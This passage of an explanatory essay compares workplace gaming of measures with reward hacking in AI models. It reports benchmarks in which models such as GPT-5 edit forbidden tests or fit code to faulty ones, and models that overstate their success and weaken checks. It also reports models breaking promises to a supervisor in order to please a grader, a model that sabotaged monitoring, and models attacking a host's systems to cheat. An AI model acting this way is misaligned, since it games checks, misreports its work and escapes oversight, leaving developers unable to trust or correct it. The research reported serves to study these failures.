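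AI weakens the checks by making it easy to produce long pull requests that nobody needs. A developer who wanted to inflate her count could have started when she got the tools and become better at it over time. The researchers say the main alternative explanation is that developers began responding to the target when they adopted the tools. Still, a needless pull request, unlike a needless prompt, has to pass some kind of review.

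Code review became less thorough. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. This resembles the multitask problem because the target rewarded merging code but not reviewing it carefully. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss defects that surface later and code that is hard to maintain.

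He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound on what other companies could expect. The company they studied was young and keen on AI, did not limit spending on the tools, and had a lot of new code. The gain from adoption was 44 per cent in codebases started since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, where it could have been due to chance.

### Whether to rank people, and by what

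The best argument for token rankings is that people have to try a tool before they can benefit from it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's ranking but told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Conaway adds that a ranking can identify heavy users who have found good methods and could teach them to others. The study of pull requests gives the argument for rankings some support because output rose with accumulated use, but productive developers may simply use AI more. An engineer also doesn't learn to use the tool better by leaving an agent running overnight on a pointless task.

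Conaway hopes heavy users will teach others their methods, but rankings can also discourage this. DORA has heard of developers who kept their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues. Conaway concludes that the drawbacks largely outweigh the benefits and suggests measuring tokens by team, application or type of use.

Shopify built the first token leaderboard that Gergely knows of. It kept the figures but renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly spikes. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders what they are doing, which would make pointless use embarrassing. Gergely thinks this approach has worked well, though much of his evidence is Thawar's own account.

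Other companies now limit AI use. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports caps at Meta and AT&T as well. A cap limits waste but doesn't show a company which of the remaining tokens are useful.

Some firms are trying to measure results. Salesforce has introduced "Agentic Work Units", meant to count work that AI completes. The data company Starburst ignores token totals and looks at ordinary measures, such as how quickly its engineers resolve incidents. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells an AI coding agent, wants employers to rank engineers by output. An output count is closer to what an employer wants than a token count, but AI can inflate output counts too.

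In the autumn Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers' roles. According to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026), the new guidelines emphasise results for customers over the amount of AI an engineer uses. But *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company still measures AI use, so an engineer who suspects that her manager looks at those measures still has a reason to keep her numbers up.

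## AI models that satisfy the grader

Developers train the models behind AI coding tools partly by *reinforcement learning*. A model produces many answers to a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a performance measure that covers only part of what the developer wants, which leaves room for reward hacking during training and in later tests.

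*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of different graders. A model that predicts which answers people will prefer reduces many considerations to one number, which an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise. An AI judge also has blind spots. Automatic checks, such as software tests, are more objective but narrow. A program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem gives a valid proof and an invented one the same score if their answers match.

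A high score doesn't usually show whether a model followed its instructions or the grader, because the same answer satisfies both. Researchers have therefore built tasks in which the two conflict.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for 103 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which require models to fix real faults in large software projects. Each task had a written specification and tests that the model could usually see.

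In the "one-off" version, the researchers changed the expected answer in a single test, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added another that required a different answer for the same input. The instructions told models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that followed these instructions would fail, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. For SWE-bench, they confirmed that the benchmark's original correct solutions failed the altered tests.

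GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. The rates were lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, while others wrote code to fit the faulty answers.

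A pass on a one-off task could be an honest mistake, since a model might think the test shows more exactly what the user wanted. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a faulty test by claiming that this kept the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether models that made such claims had misunderstood the task. The conflicting tasks are better evidence of gaming, because a function that always gives the same output for the same input can't pass both tests.

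These rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work, where most tests agree with the specification. They also don't establish whether more capable models cheat more. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites SpecBench, a benchmark on which more capable models hacked less.

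### How much the wording matters

Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so a model that cheated to pass was still following one of its two instructions. The second version left out the request to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to shape its code to pass them. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under looser wording to 1 per cent, and o3's fell to 33 per cent.

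GPT-5's behavior changed almost completely with the strict wording, as if it had lacked some information before. Every prompt included the specification, but the strict wording added a rule for cases in which the specification and the tests disagreed.

On SWE-bench, strict wording helped much less. GPT-5 cheated on 66 per cent of the conflicting tasks under a looser prompt and 54 per cent under a strict one. But the set-up did little to reward a model for obeying. If the model explained that a test was wrong, the software returned a failure and prompted it to try again. Kerr's claims clerks were in a similar position when a claim was ambiguous.

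The researchers then let models end the session by flagging a task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on the lack of an acceptable way to stop.

Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and prevented models from editing the tests, but models could still write code to fit them.

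Clear instructions do not always prevent reward hacking. Rogero reprints a table from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing rates of reward hacking under different instructions in 2025. The rate was 80 per cent both with the original prompt and with a request not to cheat, 70 per cent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 per cent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The table omits the number of attempts, so the differences may be due to chance, but none of these requests came close to eliminating the behaviour. Unlike the strict ImpossibleBench prompt, they did not include instructions for what to do if the model got stuck.

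### Scoring a model that cheats

A tester who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it had detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
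|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

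GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. A future model that misbehaved much less would worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

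Reward hacking also occurs outside formal tests. Rogero cites a study in which Transluce, another organisation that examines AI systems, found that models often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work in coding sessions with real users. Transluce rated the behaviour as severe in nearly 2 per cent of the sessions. Rogero also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them.

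### Choosing between the grader and the developer

ImpossibleBench shows that models sometimes violate their instructions to pass tests, but not whether they do so because they expect a grader to reward it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models would follow the grader or the developer. They gave models information about both, then reversed it.

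Researchers took versions of o3 from early and late in a training run. They trained one copy of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with these preferences swapped. They used documents because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may infer that it is being tested and choose the answer it predicts the testers will favour.

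Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

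The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader would reward, whether that was honest or not. The early version's behavior depended much less on what the grader would reward. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The documents about the leadership were essential to the design. In preliminary experiments with documents about only one party, models sometimes inferred that others wanted the same thing, so a model that copied the grader's preference might have been trying to please the user. Giving the grader and the leadership opposite preferences removes that explanation.

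Højmark and colleagues also ran tests with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the other party was the leadership, users or European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed much less over training, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

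Some choices may still reflect what the model recalled. In one transcript, the late version recalled what the grader and the leadership each wanted, and chose what the grader wanted. In another, it recalled only the grader's preference, so it resembled an agent who had never heard the principal's goal. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them which pattern is more common.

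The evidence about training comes from a single run that included no safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. But a separate comparison points in the same direction. For another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short tasks was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in a copy that had learned to reward hack. For a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

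### Asking for the hack during training

A developer can also leave a faulty grader in place and change the model's instructions. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model that learned to hack its training tasks also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better.

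The technique, *inoculation prompting*, may work because it changes what the model learns from hacking. A model that hacks with permission is following its instructions, so rewarding the hack doesn't reinforce disobedience. Similarly, sales staff who mislead customers aren't gaming the revenue figure if revenue is what their director privately wants. Rogero notes, however, that researchers don't yet understand well why inoculation works.

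Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model to imitate code that passed the one test the model could see but was not a general solution. In some training runs, an "inoculation prompt" explicitly asked for such code. When given new problems without that request, the model trained this way wrote test-gaming code less often than a model trained on the same code with ordinary prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it also produced more correct solutions than it had before training.

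Using a different prompt in training may explain some of this effect, but it does not explain most of it, because unrelated instructions, such as a request to avoid a certain programming language, worked much worse. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the effect to having any fixed prompt during training.

Inoculation makes hacking less likely by default, but the model can still do it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly every time when their training prompts described it, and almost never after the researchers removed the description. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code after telling them to be malicious. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but a prompt telling them they were evil brought the bad behaviour back.

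The method also requires a developer to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. Wichers and colleagues found signs that it worked less well with longer training, and they tested it only on models trained to imitate examples. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, though Anthropic has used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

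### The multitask model applied to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to these systems. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort, such as computation, among several dimensions of quality. Let w be the value of a dimension to the principal and r the weight that the grader gives it. A number L, between 0 and 1, represents the pull of the grader relative to the goal that the model has internalised. The model behaves as if each dimension had this weight:

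graded: L·r + (1 − L)·w

ungraded: (1 − L)·w

Suppose a coding model can work on passing the tests and on making its code easy to maintain. The developer values these equally, so w = (1, 1), but the grader checks only the tests, with r = 1. If L is 0.6, the effective weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 on the tests and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 on maintainability.

Let the quality of each be the square root of the effort it receives, and let the total effort be 1. The model then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, 1 to 0.16, so the tests get 0.86 and maintenance gets 0.14. The value to the developer is √0.86 + √0.14 = 1.30. An equal split would give 2 × √0.5 = 1.41. The table repeats the calculation for other values of L.

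| L | Effort on tests | Effort on maintenance | Value to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.406 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.300 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 |

Wang and Huang prove that the agent falls short of the ideal whenever L is above zero and the grader misses at least one dimension. An ungraded dimension keeps only the fraction 1 − L of its true weight, while every graded one keeps more, so effort moves towards what the grader checks. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation, not a bug developers can correct.

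The proof is sound, but most of the conclusion comes from assuming that L is above zero. Wang and Huang defend the assumption by arguing that training would be useless if models did not respond to evaluation. This shows that a grader must influence how a model develops, but not that the finished model will follow the grader where it differs from the intended goal, since training might have taught the model that goal.

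Even if L is always above zero, its size matters. When L is 0.2, the developer in the example loses less than 1 per cent of the possible value, and few people would call that a serious failure. Wang and Huang do not measure L for any model.

Some of their further claims do not follow from the model, including the claim that an agent puts too little effort into a graded dimension whenever r is less than w. If r is 0.9 in the example with L at 0.6, the effective weight on the tests falls to 0.94. The agent still puts 0.85 of its effort into them, far more than the ideal 0.5, because the division of effort depends on the relative weights and maintenance has lost much more weight.

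They also argue that reward hacking grows without limit as developers give agents more tools. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, each of which might interact badly, and a developer can't feasibly check them all. The share of quality that the grader covers therefore falls towards zero as tools are added. But low coverage need not cause a large loss. Suppose the grader checks one of 100 equally valuable dimensions, with r = 1 and L = 0.6 as before. The agent reaches 99 per cent of the ideal value, compared with 92 per cent when the grader checks one of two, because it takes only a little effort away from each ungraded dimension. If r on the graded dimension were 100, the agent would reach only 17 per cent. The loss therefore depends on how heavily the developer rewards the graded part as well as on how much the grader misses.

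The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. It is probably most useful for separating two remedies. A developer can extend the grader to more dimensions, or try to lower L so that the model takes more care over the ungraded ones. Wang and Huang call the ungraded share *contract incompleteness*, after the economists' term for agreements that leave some matters unspecified. In their economic model, only the internalised goal protects the ungraded dimensions.

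Wang and Huang suggest estimating L by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer than the others to doing this, and its late version of o3 responded much more strongly to the grader than the early one. But a single number for each model would be misleading. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 would need an L near 1 under the loose instructions and near 0 under the strictest. Wang and Huang accept that L describes behaviour and is not a fixed property of a model's design, so an estimate made under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to behaviour under another.

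## What gaming shows about how precisely people take on assigned goals

GPT-5 followed the tests under one prompt and the specification under another. People can also work towards goals that others choose, and almost every job depends on this ability. Some AI researchers treat it as evidence about how minds plan. Gaming complicates that evidence because an employee who games a measure is planning well for something her employer did not want.

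### One planner, many goals

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, uses the term *general-purpose search* for a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan to achieve it. Such a process is *retargetable*, meaning that someone can give it a different goal without rebuilding it. A car's navigation system is retargetable only within narrow limits, because it can plan a route to any address on its map but can't make other kinds of plans.

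The process can simplify the problem first instead of listing and scoring every possible plan, which would take far too long. In a maze, a planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to decide which corridors to try first. In a discussion of his article *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth points out that this shortcut depends on the maze but not on the goal, since it helps with a route between any two points. Much of what an employee knows can likewise serve different goals. Someone who knows who approves purchases and how long approval takes can use that knowledge to speed up one project or hold up another.

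As evidence that people plan this way, Wentworth describes the job of a man called Benito. Over a couple of years, Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website, ship books abroad by Christmas and answer neighbours who complained about a party. He probably did not have a separate mental mechanism for each task. Wentworth concludes that people have one search process and constantly retarget it.

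Gaming gives this argument some support. Staff at the training centres kept track of trainees to help them find work, and used the same knowledge to decide whose files to close on 30 June. If they could plan only for the goal they had learned to plan for, they should have been much worse at choosing which files to close.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, doubts that anyone could easily redirect an adult human to a new goal, even if they could read and edit the person's brain. He expects capable systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to the work they trained on. If a planner compares only ten plans, most of the intelligence is in whatever produced those ten. Another participant in the discussion cites Stockfish, a chess program that uses shortcuts to find winning moves. Making it collect as many pawns as possible would require replacing many of those shortcuts. The same participant argues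 that people are uneven too, and find it much easier to pursue status than to build large iron cubes.

Wentworth concedes that most people "mostly just operate out of cache", that is, they reuse stored solutions. The clerks at Kerr's insurance company, for example, picked up the pay-it-out rule from colleagues. A whole office can therefore game a measure even when only one person has planned anything.

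The more important limit on the argument is that people can plan for an assigned goal as a step towards something else, as Benito's job shows. He may have found those 13 beds for his salary, for his friends or because he believed in the project, and his plan could have been equally good in each case. Similarly, a planner that splits a problem into parts sets itself many temporary goals, all of which serve a larger one. Benito's job therefore doesn't show that an assigned goal can become the one that everything else serves.

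Wentworth's proposal about AI depends on the stronger kind of retargeting. He suggests that if researchers could read a system's internal workings well enough, they could find its search process and its own concept of what its users intend, and connect the two. This would change only the outermost goal, and the system could still set itself smaller ones. He thinks the same operation would probably work on a person, but that the result would pursue one target single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human. By his account, then, ordinary employees are not examples of this kind of retargeting.

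### Four explanations of the same discount

A software saleswoman offers a customer a 20 per cent discount for signing by 31 March, although her employer wants profitable sales. At least four explanations fit her behaviour.

The employee may be able to plan precisely for whatever goal she is given, but the company directed her planning at the reward. It gave her a formula with rates, a threshold and a date, but only a general hope about profit. She pursued the formula precisely. If the company had defined the profit goal as clearly and given it the same weight, she would have pursued profit just as well. This explanation accounts for how closely gaming follows the details of a reward scheme.

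Or she may never have adopted the assigned objective as her own goal. She wants a house and the respect of her colleagues, and she sells software to get them. This would explain why she works hard, why she games the measure, and why firms have to pay people.

A third possibility is that she understood the company's objective only coarsely, as the measure itself, her sales total. Nobody can keep every consideration behind a company's strategy in mind, but she sees that total every day. She may sincerely believe that the company wants her to raise it, either because nobody told her more or because the number gradually replaced in her mind what they had told her.

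Finally, she may have taken on the intended goal and still want the money. She would gain from any discount below 50 per cent, but stops at 20 per cent because she would feel bad about giving away more. This is similar to Wang and Huang's formula, in which a grader's pull competes with an internalised goal. It explains why some people game a little but stop well short of what would pay them most.

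The explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose the company drops the commission, pays the salesperson a flat salary and tells her clearly to sell at a profit. If the commission had only redirected her planning, she should now plan for profit with the same skill. If she was only serving her own interests, she should stop offering the discounts and stop making any effort that no longer benefits her. If she mistook the sales total for the goal, she should keep raising it. If her wish to make a profit for the company was competing with her wish for money, she should now give profit more weight. The table adds three other changes.

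| Explanation | Bonus removed | Measure replaced | Person asked to state the goal | Nobody can check quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning pointed at the payoff | Pursues the assigned objective with equal skill | Learns the new rules and games them | States it correctly | Quality falls under a bonus but holds on a flat wage |
| Objective only serves the person's own ends | Stops gaming, and does only what still benefits her | Games the new measure if the reward is worth the trouble | States it correctly if knowing it is useful | Quality falls even on a flat wage |
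| Objective arrived as the measure | Goes on raising the measure | Keeps to the old number or adopts the new one in good faith | Names the measure | No change, and no concealment |
| Intended goal competes with the payoff | Games less, and quality recovers | Games less where the harm is greater | States it correctly, perhaps with excuses | Quality falls only part of the way |

When there is a bonus, the first two explanations predict nearly the same behaviour. They differ mainly in what they predict a person will do when she knows the goal, has fixed pay and expects nobody to check her work. Asking her to state the goal only helps distinguish the third explanation from the others.

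### How the predictions fare

When the rewards stopped, the Fujian factory workers' defect rate returned to about its baseline, and participation in the Kenyan exams fell back to normal. Neither group kept pursuing the measure for its own sake. In the laboratory, however, the managers in Choi and colleagues' experiments went on maximising the measure without an incentive, and Bentley's chess players stayed biased towards material after their boss had gone. These results are the best evidence that a measure can replace a goal.

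Replacing the measure quickly changed behaviour. When the Labor Department started to measure trainees' third month, the training centres began to help them through it and lost contact with them afterwards. Campbell's nail factory switched from large nails to small ones. The centres' behaviour gives little support to the idea of competing goals, because staff who cared a good deal about trainees' later careers might have telephoned some of them in the fourth month.

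People who gamed could often say what the goal was, or showed that they knew it. The Kenyan teachers claimed to have set homework that their pupils never saw, and the Microsoft engineer described some prompts as pointless. Whoever altered answer sheets in Chicago knew that the answers were meant to show what pupils had learned. Ambulance staff who changed a time to just under eight minutes presumably knew that the times were meant to show how quickly ambulances arrived. The Texarkana contractors did name the test score as their goal, but only after an evaluator had caught them.

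The results from the Chicago envelope packers come closest to separating the first two explanations. The workers on a flat wage knew what the charity wanted and earned the same whatever they did, yet they kept much worse records than the piece-rate group. If people planned around whatever objective an employer gave them, the flat-wage workers should have kept equally good records. But they were temporary workers on a two-day job, who had little reason to care about the charity and may not have realised how many mistakes they were making.

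The JTPA caseworkers who favoured the hardest cases are the strongest example on the other side, although they may have been following an ethic they brought to the job. The hospital doctors who shortened waits and probably saved lives fit every explanation, because meeting the target mostly served the patients' interests.

Together, the field cases make the third explanation unlikely for most of the gaming that people hid. They are clearer evidence of precise planning than of precise adoption of a goal, since a person can work out exactly which twelve files to hold back while pursuing only her own purpose.

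### Obstacles to reading goals from behaviour

Because people choose their jobs, it is hard to tell whether a pay plan has changed their goals. Steep commissions attract people who respond to them, and those who dislike the work leave. Suppose that 20 of 100 new salespeople are inclined to game the plan. After three years, 16 of those 20 remain, but only 32 of the other 80. The share inclined to game the plan has risen from a fifth to a third, though nobody's goals have changed. A researcher who compared new and experienced staff might wrongly conclude that the plan had gradually changed people.

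Averages create a similar difficulty. If a bonus reduces the time workers spend on quality by a fifth, each worker may have cut back a little, or one in five may have stopped altogether. The first pattern suggests that goals compete within each person, while in the second, four out of five workers did not change their behaviour. The Chicago estimate implies that no cheating was detectable in about 95 per cent of classrooms in a given year, which is better evidence of how much teachers vary than of how a typical teacher behaves.

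Managers also order some of the gaming. A nurse doesn't decide to cancel planned operations during the week when the government measures waiting times. If her manager asks her to keep patients in ambulances until a doctor is free, and she does, the hospital is gaming its target, but she has followed her assigned objective exactly. Hospital records of waiting times don't show who gave the order, so evidence that an organisation gamed its target can hide evidence that its staff followed their assigned goals precisely.

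We also can't judge how precisely people take on a goal unless they were given a precise one. Kerr's shoebox of interchangeable mission statements suggests that many employers never state a precise goal. If employees in such firms pursue a number, we can't tell whether they failed to take on a richer goal or never received one.

Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour might not show how precisely they had taken on an assigned goal. AI researchers face the same problem when they ask what training has produced. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes three kinds of system: those that want to be selected for use, or something close to that, such as reward; *schemers*, which seek selection as a way to gain power for some long-term goal; and *kludges*, which pursue a collection of things that happened to score well in training. All three can behave identically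 while selection lasts. Similarly, three employees might get the same appraisals even though one wants the bonus, another wants a promotion so that she can later run the firm her own way, and the third has habits that happen to please her manager.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore uses "motivation" to predict a system's outputs from its inputs, without claiming that anything inside the system corresponds to a motive. By this standard, saying that the saleswoman wanted commission means that this description predicts her discounts. That is enough for an employer designing a pay plan, but not for Wentworth's argument, which is about the internal process.

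### Pay and training

Even if the cases settled how people take on goals, applying the answer to AI would need another step, because training changes the system itself. A bonus is offered to an adult who already has aims of her own. She weighs the offer against them and remains much the same person whether or not she accepts.

A simple form of reinforcement learning makes the difference clear. The model gives an answer a, to which it had assigned the probability π(a), and the grader returns a reward R. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, by a step of size η:

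θ ← θ + η·R·∇log π(a)

The last term is the direction that makes the same answer more likely. Suppose that a model either solves a problem honestly or hard-codes the expected output, and that its probability of hard-coding is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, this probability is one half. If the model then hard-codes the output and earns R = 1, with η = 1, θ rises by 0.5 and the probability becomes 0.62. The reward affects only the size of the step, and the model may have no information that a reward exists.

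The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained system aims at. If someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was probably about finding and lifting rubbish. It doesn't automatically make the robot want button presses. For the same reason, Turner has objected to comparing AI systems to the residents of Hanoi in 1902, who bred rats after the government began to pay for rat tails. The rat breeders already wanted money, whereas an AI system doesn't start out wanting reward.

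His objection applies to much of the evidence from workplaces. A worker offered a bonus can try something she has never done before, while the basic algorithm strengthens only answers that the model has already given. Workers in Fujian also had no more reason to rush once the bonus ended, whereas θ keeps its value after training, so the model may go on hard-coding without further reward. Gaming that outlasts its reward is a sign of surrogation in a person, but in a model it may show only that training worked.

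Several people have disputed Turner's conclusion. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern, who argues that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A system that predicts how much reward each action will bring, and picks the action with the most, does aim at reward. Turner had limited his argument mainly to algorithms that don't plan in this way. He has since accepted that language models learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present from the start and training can strengthen them. He now considers systems that seek reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself.

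Turner also separates seeking reward for its own sake from finding unintended ways to do a task, such as hard-coding the output of a test. Most of the cheating in ImpossibleBench could be the second kind. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is harder for him to explain away. The late version of o3 they tested usually did what it had learned the grader would reward, even if that meant leaving the task unfinished. That resembles Turner's own description of a reward-seeker, which would rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward. But the model never tried to tamper with the reward itself, which his published prediction requires, and its beliefs about the grader came from documents the researchers had written for it. The result suggests that a trained model can sometimes resemble an employee who wants the bonus, but it doesn't show that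 training usually has this effect.

### Which human evidence to use

Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argue that people are nonetheless the best available evidence about how a mind comes to value anything. Some people care about their families, animals or even diamonds, so some real process must have produced those values, and researchers can try to find it. A theory about an imagined machine may not describe any real process. Turner and Pope don't propose to copy evolution.

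Critics reply that many researchers have already considered how people come to care about one another and concluded that the mechanisms would not carry over to machines. People have roughly similar power, for instance, which gives them reasons to cooperate that a far more powerful machine would lack. Turner and Pope's supporters answer that some people care about children and animals, who have little power over them. Another critic compares the proposal to saying that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy, which is true but doesn't tell anyone how to build a reactor.

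The argument does suggest looking at different human evidence, because training is more like upbringing or a professional education than like a bonus. The relevant question about the JTPA caseworkers would then be how they came to prefer the neediest applicants, and the studies of the programme didn't cover that. Bentley's chess players are a rare case in which researchers watched people's judgement change after they had acted on a measure, though only over a few dozen boards.

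Some lessons about gaming apply however an agent acquires its goal. Baker's angle describes the relationship between a measure and the value it stands for, so anything that responds to a distorted measure will tend to put effort in the wrong places, whether out of greed, out of habit or because an algorithm has adjusted its numbers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe one way such distortion arises in AI. People who specify a reward often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will help bring it about. A household robot rewarded both for clearing the gutter and for fetching the ladder may fetch the ladder when the gutter doesn't need clearing. This resembles surrogation, except that the principal makes the mistake.

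Rates of gaming among people are a less reliable guide. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems lack the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people. A teacher who thinks of altering an answer sheet risks her job and her colleagues' good opinion. The rate of detectable cheating in Chicago classrooms, 4 or 5 per cent, reflects those risks as well as the rewards, so the same rate would mean something different in a group that didn't face those risks.

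Methods of detecting gaming transfer better from people to AI models than rates of gaming do, because the methods work without any assumption about motive. The Kenyan researchers gave a second exam that carried no prize, and Chicago retested suspicious classes under supervision. A developer can similarly test a model on problems that its grader never scored. Workplace studies could also borrow from AI research. To adapt the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, an employer could tell half of a group of new staff that the bonus panel values speed and the director values accuracy, and tell the other half the reverse. None of the workplace studies ran such a test, which would show whether people followed the director or the panel when both goals were equally clear.
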